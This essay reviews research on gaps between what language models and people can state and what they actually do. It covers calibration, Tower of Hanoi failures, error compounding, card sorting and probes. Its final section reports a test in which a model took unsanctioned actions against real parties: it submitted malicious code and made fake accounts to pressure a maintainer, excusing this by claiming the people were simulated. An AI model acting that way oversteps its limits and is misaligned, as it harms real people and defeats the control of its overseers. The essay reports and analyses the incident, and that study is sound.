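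In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash says that people who predict 18 correct answers and get 15 will typically then estimate about 16. According to the article, only the humans appeared able to adjust in this way. But after the trivia game, people lowered their estimate to below the score expected from guessing, although their prediction had been nearly right.

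Averages can hide errors, since one person's guess that is three too high cancels out another's that is three too low. Cash and colleagues therefore also measured how far each estimate was from the score in either direction. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved after both tasks it did, from 2.5 questions off to 2.1 in the trivia game and from 4.0 to 3.6 on the university questions. People's estimates improved clearly in the drawing game, from 3.0 off to 2.4. Their improvement on the university questions was larger than Haiku's but only marginally significant, and their trivia estimates didn't improve.

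Cash and colleagues suggest that people adjust because they notice how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models have no such experience. If so, people and models would differ in kind, because the cause would be different. But this doesn't explain Haiku, as they acknowledge, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also improved at trivia. It's safer to conclude that the ChatGPT and Gemini models they tested adjusted badly.

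The models' predictions were also only weakly related to their abilities. On trivia, Gemini and Haiku both predicted 14.8 correct answers, though Haiku got over three more right than Gemini. Sonnet had the highest score and made the lowest prediction. When confidence barely changes with performance, a strong performer will seem underconfident and a weak one overconfident, even if neither has a general tendency to overrate itself.

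A separate issue is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the drawing game, people scored 0.79, ChatGPT-4 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. People and ChatGPT-4 were also overconfident about much the same drawings, with a correlation of 0.91. At trivia, people scored 0.50 and Sonnet scored 0.65. On this evidence, how models differ from people depends on the task.

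None of this tests the illusion of explanatory depth directly, because nobody had to explain anything. Trivia questions are a particularly poor test of it, since Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion much weaker for facts than for mechanisms. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer ones.

### Is the models' confidence a different thing?

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* makes the stronger claim that confidence in people and in GPT-4, a 2023 model, comes from fundamentally different mechanisms. In the study, people's confidence fell as tasks got harder, while GPT-4's stayed high throughout. But GPT-4 was more accurate than people on every task, and its accuracy fell less on the hardest one, so its confidence should have fallen less too. That can explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

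Models' stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), which tested 2024 models including GPT-4o, tried asking for a confidence score first and for the answer in a separate prompt. This significantly reduced overconfidence and made the scores vary with difficulty more as people's do. Insensitivity to difficulty is therefore unlikely to be a fixed property of the models.

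Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, by looking at the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats this as an implicit measure, and regards what the model writes when asked as the true test of its self-assessment. Cash and colleagues note that the internal probabilities tend to predict accuracy fairly well. A model may therefore have usable information about its own reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, much as Llama 3.1 assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences that it couldn't pick out when asked.

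### Questions from the model's own explanation

In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) tested whether models can answer questions about what they have explained, without measuring confidence. They took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each concept, a model wrote a detailed explanation and then multiple-choice questions based on it. The model also reworded each question three times, which made 20 questions per concept. It then answered them all without seeing the explanation.

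The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B. They generally did worse on their own questions than on the original MMLU-Pro questions, and Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that the models explain concepts better than they understand them.

This is closer to a knowing–doing gap than anything in the research on confidence, but nobody graded the explanations, and the model also supplied the answers that counted as correct. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was wrong, that the question was ambiguous or that the model couldn't answer a good question. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro accept all three possibilities but argue that a low score reveals an inconsistency in every case. That may be true, but an inconsistency isn't necessarily a failure to use something the model had explained correctly.

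They also emphasize that scores fell most in subjects such as biology and psychology, where the models had started highest. But the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.36, so one accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. When two measures are this weakly correlated, the highest scores on the first tend to fall furthest on the second by chance alone.

The reworded questions provide a cleaner result, because they don't depend on the answer key:

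answer consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) ÷ (number of answers)

Four identical answers score 1. The paper gives 0 as the score when every answer is different, but with four answers the formula gives 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.85, so it must have changed its answer on 20% to 60% of the questions, depending on how many different answers it gave to each one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 0.97, the range is 4% to 12%.

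Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the most consistent models here, but they also rejected their own examples most often in the potemkin study. A model can evidently give the same answer to four versions of a question and still be inconsistent when it switches from producing an example to judging one. No people took the Explain-Query-Test, although a teacher could do something similar by writing an exam from their own lecture notes and taking it a week later without the notes.

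## Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

People who know how to subtract can get 52 − 37 wrong in two ways. They might make a slip, such as writing 12 − 7 = 6, and get the same problem right next time. Or they might have a bug, a flaw in their procedure that repeatedly produces the same kind of mistake. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger one will answer 25, because 5 − 3 = 2 and 7 − 2 = 5.

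In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton wrote a program that works out a pupil's bugs from wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, report that researchers had used this program and its successor on thousands of pupils' work and compiled an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, calls the variety of bugs surprisingly large. Many bugs don't show up on easy problems. The pupil who answers 25 would get 58 − 23 right because it needs no borrowing. A keystone for subtraction would therefore have to include problems that expose every bug in the catalogue.

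Brown and VanLehn theorize that pupils improvise when they get stuck. Suppose a pupil who has learned to borrow, but not from a zero, tries 305 − 48, which is 257. The pupil needs to borrow a ten for the ones column, but the tens digit is zero. The pupil might add the ten without taking it from anywhere, which leads to 267, or take it straight from the hundreds, which leads to 167. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a summary of this work, calls these improvisations repairs and notes that pupils often have several bugs at once.

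A pupil who gets stuck in the same place on different days may choose a different repair each time. VanLehn found that some pupils switched bugs between tests without any teaching in between, which he and Brown call bug migration. The cause is simple, since the pupil is missing one step and fills it in differently on each occasion. Anyone who looked instead for a single mistaken rule behind the answers would not find one, and might call the pupil incoherent.

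The pupils took written subtraction tests without having to explain the method, so the results don't give a failure rate among pupils who could explain it. In *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, VanLehn (1985) argues that pupils work out arithmetic procedures from examples rather than, as is commonly thought, by understanding the teacher's explanation. If he is right, a pupil could learn to repeat the explanation and to do the sums without connecting the two, which is a reason to expect a gap.

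### Comprehension without competence

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) makes a very similar argument about language models. Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. It answered that 9.11 is larger and that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21. But when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the model gave a correct method and used the same two numbers as an example, this time concluding that 9.90 is larger. GPT-4o made the same mistake and also described the method correctly.

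Many children also think 9.11 is larger than 9.9, because 11 is larger than 9. That reason is mistaken, but it fits their conclusion. Claude gave a stranger explanation, writing that 9.11 is larger "since 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which is a reason for the opposite answer.

Zhang attributes such failures to three features of language models. The first is that a model learns what "9.11" means from every context, including dates and software versions. When Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, the words "9.11 is a", its continuations included "day" and "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". The second is that the layers that must produce a result such as 43 × 78 = 3354 store patterns from training instead of a general method for multiplying. The third is that training rewards a model for predicting explanations and calculations but doesn't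 make it use one for the other.

To look for separate pathways, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms each: an explanation of the procedure, a calculation in symbols and a calculation in words. LLaMA2-7B-chat's internal representations of the explanations formed clusters well away from both kinds of calculation. This is weak evidence of separate pathways. A paragraph about how to multiply differs from an equation in wording and purpose, so we would expect a model to represent them differently even if it used the same knowledge for both. A better test would be to change the part of the model that handles explanations and check whether its calculations change too.

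Zhang also argues that no choice of weights would let a model multiply exactly in a single pass, and sees writing out the steps as a workaround that leaves this limit in place. By that standard, most people aren't competent at multiplication either, since few can produce 3354 without working through intermediate results. Zhang expects the split between explaining and executing to persist in larger models and in reasoning models, but tested no reasoning models.

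### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about models that know a procedure but can't carry it out uses the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, you move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, then move the nine onto it. You move the nine the same way, starting with the top eight. The rule is short, but a puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks.

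In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move, and one wrong move counted as failure. They solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at about eight or nine disks.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers had expected following a solution to be much easier than finding one, and they took the result as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

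They got the same result with Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that involves trying every legal move and going back when stuck. A model that followed it would have to do far more work than writing out the solution, so only the Hanoi result is a fair test of following a known procedure.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, raised three objections:

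- **Output length.** A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). Some models also stopped early and wrote that they did not want to make the answer too long.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In a third puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the models got no credit for failing to find one.
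- **Code.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about the river puzzle is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version. They point out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. But nobody had given the models an algorithm for that puzzle, so they may have failed because they didn't find the solution.

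The objection about length explains much less. The models began to fail several disks below the limit, as Lawsen concedes, and with ten disks their first wrong move typically came around move 100, a tenth of the way through. Running out of space doesn't cause an illegal move that early. The models also wrote less reasoning near the point of failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions the suggestion that they implicitly recognised they couldn't finish, but a shorter chain of thought could have other causes.

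Shojaee and colleagues answer the objection about code by saying that they wanted to test reasoning, and they compare a model that writes a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in studying a knowing–doing gap, the program is useful as evidence of knowing. It has to specify every move, so writing it is more demanding than describing the procedure in words. The model could still have memorised the program, since programs for this puzzle are common online.

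Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore write the procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out by hand, which is a knowing–doing gap as defined here. It is unclear whether the model failed because it didn't understand the rule or because it couldn't apply it a thousand times without a mistake.

### What a small error rate does to a long task

If someone makes each move correctly with probability p, and mistakes on different moves are independent, the chance of completing n moves without a mistake is pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. A person or model that accurate surely has some grasp of the rule, but would usually fail the puzzle.

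The models Apple tested were less accurate than that. A first mistake at around move 100 suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, the chance of making 1,023 moves without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰²³, or about one in 29,000. In a test with 25 attempts per puzzle, this would look like total failure.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether sampling could explain the failure. They turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, and the model still failed, one disk earlier than before. This rules out bad luck in sampling as the main cause, but not compounding errors, because a model that always takes the most likely token can still get a move wrong.

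Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half:

longest task = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step, which would barely show on most benchmarks, allows for a task ten times longer.

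The formula is only a first approximation, because real error rates aren't constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant rate fits the failures of language models poorly. They propose that each token adds a little noise to the model's internal calculation, and that an answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. In the simplest case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of c steps is

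accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. The table compares this with a constant error rate, choosing both so that accuracy is 63% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

When noise accumulates, a model does almost perfectly on short tasks, then gets much worse over a fairly narrow range of task lengths. This looks like the collapse that Apple reported, even though the model's grasp of the rule hasn't changed.

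The formula fit most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli gave to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One was a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle with the algorithm in the prompt and the disks relabelled at random, so that the models couldn't repeat a memorised solution. A good fit doesn't prove that noise is the cause, since the formula has two adjustable numbers. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula did fit once they made the model follow a single method. If they are right, the model resembled the pupils who switched from one repair to another, but they only inferred the switching from its scores.

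Sinha and colleagues found that errors also increase because earlier mistakes in a conversation lead to new ones. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, was almost perfect on the first step, but when it didn't write out any reasoning, fewer than half of its runs were still correct after 15 steps. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more new mistakes. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this problem. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

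### One move at a time

Asking for one move at a time directly tests whether a model grasps the rule. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model without reasoning training. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The software asked for the same move several times, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error.

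Voting works this well because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, the chance that a wrong move gets three votes ahead first is about (0.001 ÷ 0.999)³, or one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would have essentially no chance of finishing.

A model can apply the Hanoi rule correctly in nearly every position and still fail when it has to write out hundreds of moves in one go. These errors are slips. Voting would not correct a bug, because the model would give the same wrong answer each time.

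Some errors in Checkers Jumping look more like bugs. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time, without tools. On the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% in every position. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but on the larger boards they got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. Extra votes didn't help, because the models kept agreeing on the same wrong move. Different models had trouble in different positions, so the positions weren't simply hard for every model.

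Pushkin and Abbé then asked the models to write out eight moves ahead instead of one, and to compare predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved a puzzle with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models' errors are as consistent as a pupil's subtraction bugs, but they seem to depend on how much of the problem the model works through at once. A pupil would probably not get rid of a subtraction bug by doing more of the sum.

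GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, and results for newer models on these puzzles, with or without code, are hard to find. Models from early 2025 could already write the few lines of code that solve the Hanoi puzzle, so there is little reason to doubt that newer ones can.

### Would people do any better?

Some people responded to Apple by saying that a person would also fail to write out a thousand moves correctly. Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that people are quite reliable once they have learned a task, and even improve with practice. Neither side tested anyone. Psychologists have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades, but mostly to study how people find the solution, and mostly with three to five disks, which take 7 to 31 moves.

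People also normally play with real disks, so they can see the position and don't have to remember it. That makes their task more like Meyerson and colleagues' version, where each prompt gave the current position. A fair comparison with the models Apple tested would have people write out the whole list of moves without a board, though they could use scratch paper. Many would surely slip within 1,023 moves, but how many, and how soon, is a guess.

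### Describing one's own method

A model or a person can also carry out a procedure successfully and then describe a different one. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, because they can't observe the actual cause.

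In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The sum was right and carrying is a correct way to add, so this isn't a knowing–doing gap. The description was wrong only as an account of what the model had just done. This case is better evidence than Zhang's clusters that a model can explain and calculate by different routes, because the researchers traced the calculation itself.

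The mistake also resembles the shoppers'. In both cases, the explanation was the sort people usually give, and it didn't match the cause the researchers had found. But choosing stockings is a matter of preference, and people may be better at reporting how they did a sum, which takes several steps they can notice. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 − 1 would probably say so.

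## Stating a rule and acting against it

Someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can still slip during a thousand moves, so failure is weak evidence that a person doesn't know it. It is stranger when someone states a one-line rule and breaks it on the next turn. Psychologists have seen this in young children, people with brain damage and healthy adults.

### Three-year-olds and the second rule

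In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a child sorts pictures into two trays, one showing a blue rabbit and the other a red boat. In the colour game, a red rabbit goes with the red boat. After a few cards, the experimenter announces a shape game, in which the red rabbit goes with the blue rabbit. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour.

Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996), in *An age-related dissociation between knowing rules and using them*, also tested whether the children knew the new rule. When the experimenter asked where rabbits go in the shape game, three-year-olds typically pointed to the correct tray but then put a red rabbit in the other tray.

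*Development of reference assignment in children* reports typical results for the sorting half of the test. Only 5 of 20 three-year-olds switched to the second rule, compared with 16 of 24 five-year-olds. After the switch, 93% of the children got either every card right or every card wrong, so the failures were not occasional slips.

Zelazo and his colleagues proposed that three-year-olds know both pairs of rules but can't yet use a higher rule to choose between them. Others emphasise inhibition, the ability to hold back an earlier response. *The Development of Flexible Problem Solving* describes a harder version in which children sort cards with a black border by colour and the rest by shape. Four-year-olds who pass the ordinary version usually fail this one, and many five-year-olds find it hard too. *Children Only 3 Years Old Can Succeed at Conditional “If, Then” Reasoning* connects the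 difficulty to how children treat the two features of a single object.

*Stuck in the moment* (Garcia and Dick, 2013) gave preschoolers a second sorting rule a week or a month after the first. Even after a month, and with explicit instructions, 70% still sorted by the first rule.

In 2001 Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys pointed out a flaw in the comparison between knowing and sorting. The question "Where do rabbits go?" mentions only shape, but the card shows a red rabbit. When they asked about red rabbits, children did about as badly on the questions as on the sorting. The original gap may therefore have arisen largely because the knowledge questions were easier than the sorting. Many studies of language models have the same weakness, since they compare a simple question about a rule with a task with many distractions.

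### Adults who ignore what they know

In the 1960s the psychologist Brenda Milner gave surgical patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards by colour, shape or number. The tester says only "right" or "wrong", and changes the rule without warning after ten correct answers in a row. Many patients with frontal lobe damage kept using the old rule. Some could list the possible rules, and some called a choice wrong while making it. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described this in 1964 as a dissociation between knowing and doing.

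Milner attributed the errors to difficulty overriding an established response. *An examination of perseverative errors and cognitive flexibility in autism* notes that the errors resemble those of three-year-olds. But the children are told the new rule, while the patients have to discover it, so a patient may know that colour is wrong without knowing what is right. The remarks are also clinical observations, so they don't provide a conditional failure rate.

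In 1996, John Duncan and his colleagues reported a clearer case in healthy adults, which they called goal neglect. Pairs of letters and digits flashed up side by side, and participants read out only the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign trial after trial, although they could repeat the instruction afterwards.

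Neglect was closely related to general ability. It was common among people who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar problems, and rare among those who scored above average. Patients with frontal lobe damage showed it too.

Duncan proposes that the parts of a task compete for a place in a person's mental model of what to do, and that a weak part can drop out even though the person remembers it. In a 2008 study, his group told some participants about an extra requirement, then said they wouldn't need it for the coming trials. These participants neglected the sign more than people who had never heard of the extra requirement, although both groups were doing the same task. Neglect depended more on the length of the instructions than on how much people had to do during the trials.

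Like the physics students, these healthy adults had a knowing–doing gap. Whether models have such gaps for similar reasons is harder to establish.

### Calculating the best choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave models a bandit task like the one in *PaperGuide*, with coloured buttons in place of slot-machine arms. A good player has to balance pressing the button that has paid best against learning about the others. One method, called UCB, gives each button a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it. In the researchers' worked examples, the score is

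score = average reward so far + √(1 ÷ number of presses)

Suppose you have pressed red 16 times for an average of 0.6, and blue once for 0.2. Red scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and blue scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so you should press blue. A button you have never pressed has an infinite score, so you should try every button before repeating any.

Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, had to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them, for 50 presses in each of 64 games. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But Schmied and colleagues report that it then pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried, which is called a greedy choice. The paper is unclear about whether the 21% and 58% are shares of all presses or only of those that followed a correct calculation. After a correct calculation, the model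 failed to press the right button 76% of the time on the first reading (1 − 21/87) and 79% on the second.

A greedy choice can differ from the best one only if the best button is untried. So in most of the failures, the model worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed one it had already tried. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. Evidently Gemma2 could use the information it had about the buttons, but it tended not to try new ones.

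The model probably didn't forget its calculation, because it made the calculation and the choice in the same response. The wider prompt may have contributed, since it also included an instruction to maximise total reward, and pressing a button that has given high rewards seems an obvious way to do that. The study had no human players, so we can't tell how often people would calculate the scores correctly and then press a favourite button.

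Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma2 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for choices that lead to good results. After 30,000 updates, the share of available buttons that the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. The model also copied the most frequent button in its recent history less often, with the rate falling from 70% to 35% when there had been few repetitions. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share it explored from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate UCB worked even better, and it then performed about as well as UCB.

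They conclude that training narrowed the knowing–doing gap, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27B model and trained the 2B and 9B models. The trained models explored more and earned more. We would expect this if the gap had shrunk, but also if the models had learned to choose better actions without using their calculations any more than before.

### Recognising a belief and predicting an action

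In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, scored 99.4% at identifying characters' states of mind but 27.5% at using them. These scores put its conditional failure rate (how often it failed to use a state of mind it had correctly identified) between 72% and 73%.

In these short stories, a shopper might, for example, take a carton of milk to the till without knowing that it has gone sour. The questions are whether she knows the milk is sour, what she will do next, and whether her action was reasonable.

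Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. Llama got 28.9% of the predictions and 26.2% of the judgements right. GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model from 2025, got only 3.1% of the judgements right. Scores this far below 50% suggest that the models consistently followed a wrong rule, as did the children who got every card wrong. The models may have answered as if the character knew everything the reader knows, and the researchers found errors of this sort.

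One possible explanation is that the models lack some of the reasoning needed. Another is that they have the relevant knowledge but don't reliably use it. Reminding Llama of the character's state of mind raised its share of correct predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with brief training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%, so the reminder alone accounts for most of the gain.

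That is a large recovery, but 63.2% is only 13 points better than guessing. Judgements improved much less, to about 34% with both the reminder and the training. Putting an answered question in the prompt, without any training, raised Llama's accuracy on predictions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgements to 14.0%. A model that had begun to apply its knowledge of beliefs should have improved at both, so some of the recovery may be a change in which answers the model favours.

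On DynToM, where characters' mental states change over time, the researchers gave models a table of the correct states. Llama's score rose from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 35.7% to 42.2%. Guessing would score about 13%, since each question has seven or eight options. Both models still got most questions wrong with the table, so missing information about the characters' mental states doesn't explain those errors. The models may not have known how one state leads to another, which the table didn't show.

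"Knowing" is also narrower here than in card sorting, because it refers only to knowing a fact about one shopper. To predict what she will do, the model must also use the general rule that people act on what they believe. Nobody asked the models to state that rule, though they surely could have.

The researchers cite clinical studies of people who can identify others' beliefs but have trouble using that knowledge in social situations, so this gap isn't unique to models either. They did not test people on the same stories, or any model larger than 20 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models.

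### Objecting only when asked

A similar gap appears when a question has no good answer. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with false premises, contradictions or missing information. They asked four models to answer the questions, with or without a hint to report any problem that prevented an answer, and asked in a separate prompt whether each question was flawed. The table shows the share of flawed questions in which the model pointed out a problem.

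| Model | Asked to answer | With the hint | Asked whether it was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35% | 49% | 88% |

The last column probably overstates how well the models recognize flawed questions. All 1,000 test questions were flawed, so a model that called every question flawed would score 100%. A fair test would also include sound questions.

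Some answers to flawed questions are not failures to use knowledge. In about a quarter of the 646 GPT-4 failures that Ahn and colleagues examined, GPT-4 answered a sensible part of the question and ignored the rest. One question began by equating quenching and tempering, two metal treatments, then asked about enthalpy, a measure of heat energy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without pointing out the mistake, as many students would in an exam.

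Children often answer a question without checking its premise, although Ahn and colleagues assume that people typically check first. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six worked out an age from the numbers. Most would presumably have agreed, if asked, that sheep have nothing to do with the captain's age, but like GPT-4 they seem to have treated the question as a sum.

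Further training made Qwen object more often when simply asked to answer, even when it was trained on its own earlier judgements and answers. This supports the view that Qwen already had much of the ability it needed, because none of that material came from a stronger model.

### Information that only a probe can find

In all these cases, people and models showed their knowledge by giving a correct answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead treats knowledge as information that can be read from a model's internal activity. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model, 400 medical cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. It separated the hazardous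 cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

Cash and colleagues applied AUROC to confidence. Here it is the chance that a random hazardous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would reach 50%. It doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, whereas the 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one particular threshold. A model could raise that share to 100% by flagging every case.

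Basu and colleagues subtract the two figures and report a knowing–doing gap of 53 percentage points, but the figures are different measures. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of harmless cases passed. Qwen passed 84.4% of the harmless cases, so its answers have an AUROC of about 65%. The gap is about 33 points when AUROC is used for both figures.

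Even this figure is probably too large. The software that classified Qwen's answers looked for keywords, and it missed some advice, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the software raises the share of hazards flagged from 45.1% to 72.9%, which means Qwen had flagged about 40 of the 79 hazards it seemed to have missed.

The probe may also have separated hazardous from harmless cases partly by detecting which ones were invented. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did better, but we can't tell how much of its success came from detecting hazards.

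Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information. The written case also contains everything a doctor needs to spot the hazard, but containing that information isn't the same as knowing about the hazard. As with Zhang's clusters, the better test is to change the internal activity and see whether the answers change.

Basu and colleagues tried this in several ways. With one method, they found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but adjusting the top 20 corrected none of Qwen's errors. The most successful method pushed the model's internal state towards the pattern it showed when it caught a hazard. At full strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Some of the information seems to affect what the model does, though they did not complete the control test using a random push of the same strength.

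None of the human studies counted brain activity as knowledge. If they had, far more people would probably seem to have a knowing–doing gap, including three-year-olds who couldn't answer the question about red rabbits.

### Unable to act or not moved to act

Duncan's participants presumably wanted to do the task properly, and the children had no obvious reason to prefer colour. They accepted the rule but had trouble acting on it. A person can also know that something is wrong, be able to refrain, and do it anyway. Both cases involve a gap between what people state and what they do, but a reminder might help only in the first, since someone who knowingly does wrong might need a reason to care.

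An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, raises this question about a model. The institute was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, that the usual cyber safeguards were off, and that in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

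Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

Refraining from an attack requires no skill, so a missing skill can't explain what the model did. It's still unclear whether the model considered what it knew and acted against it anyway. While acting, it often reasoned that the people were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It might have been like the three-year-olds, who gave one answer to a direct question but acted on a different one. Or it might have used the claim that the people were simulated as an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi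 and colleagues follow Anthropic in describing this as motivated reasoning.

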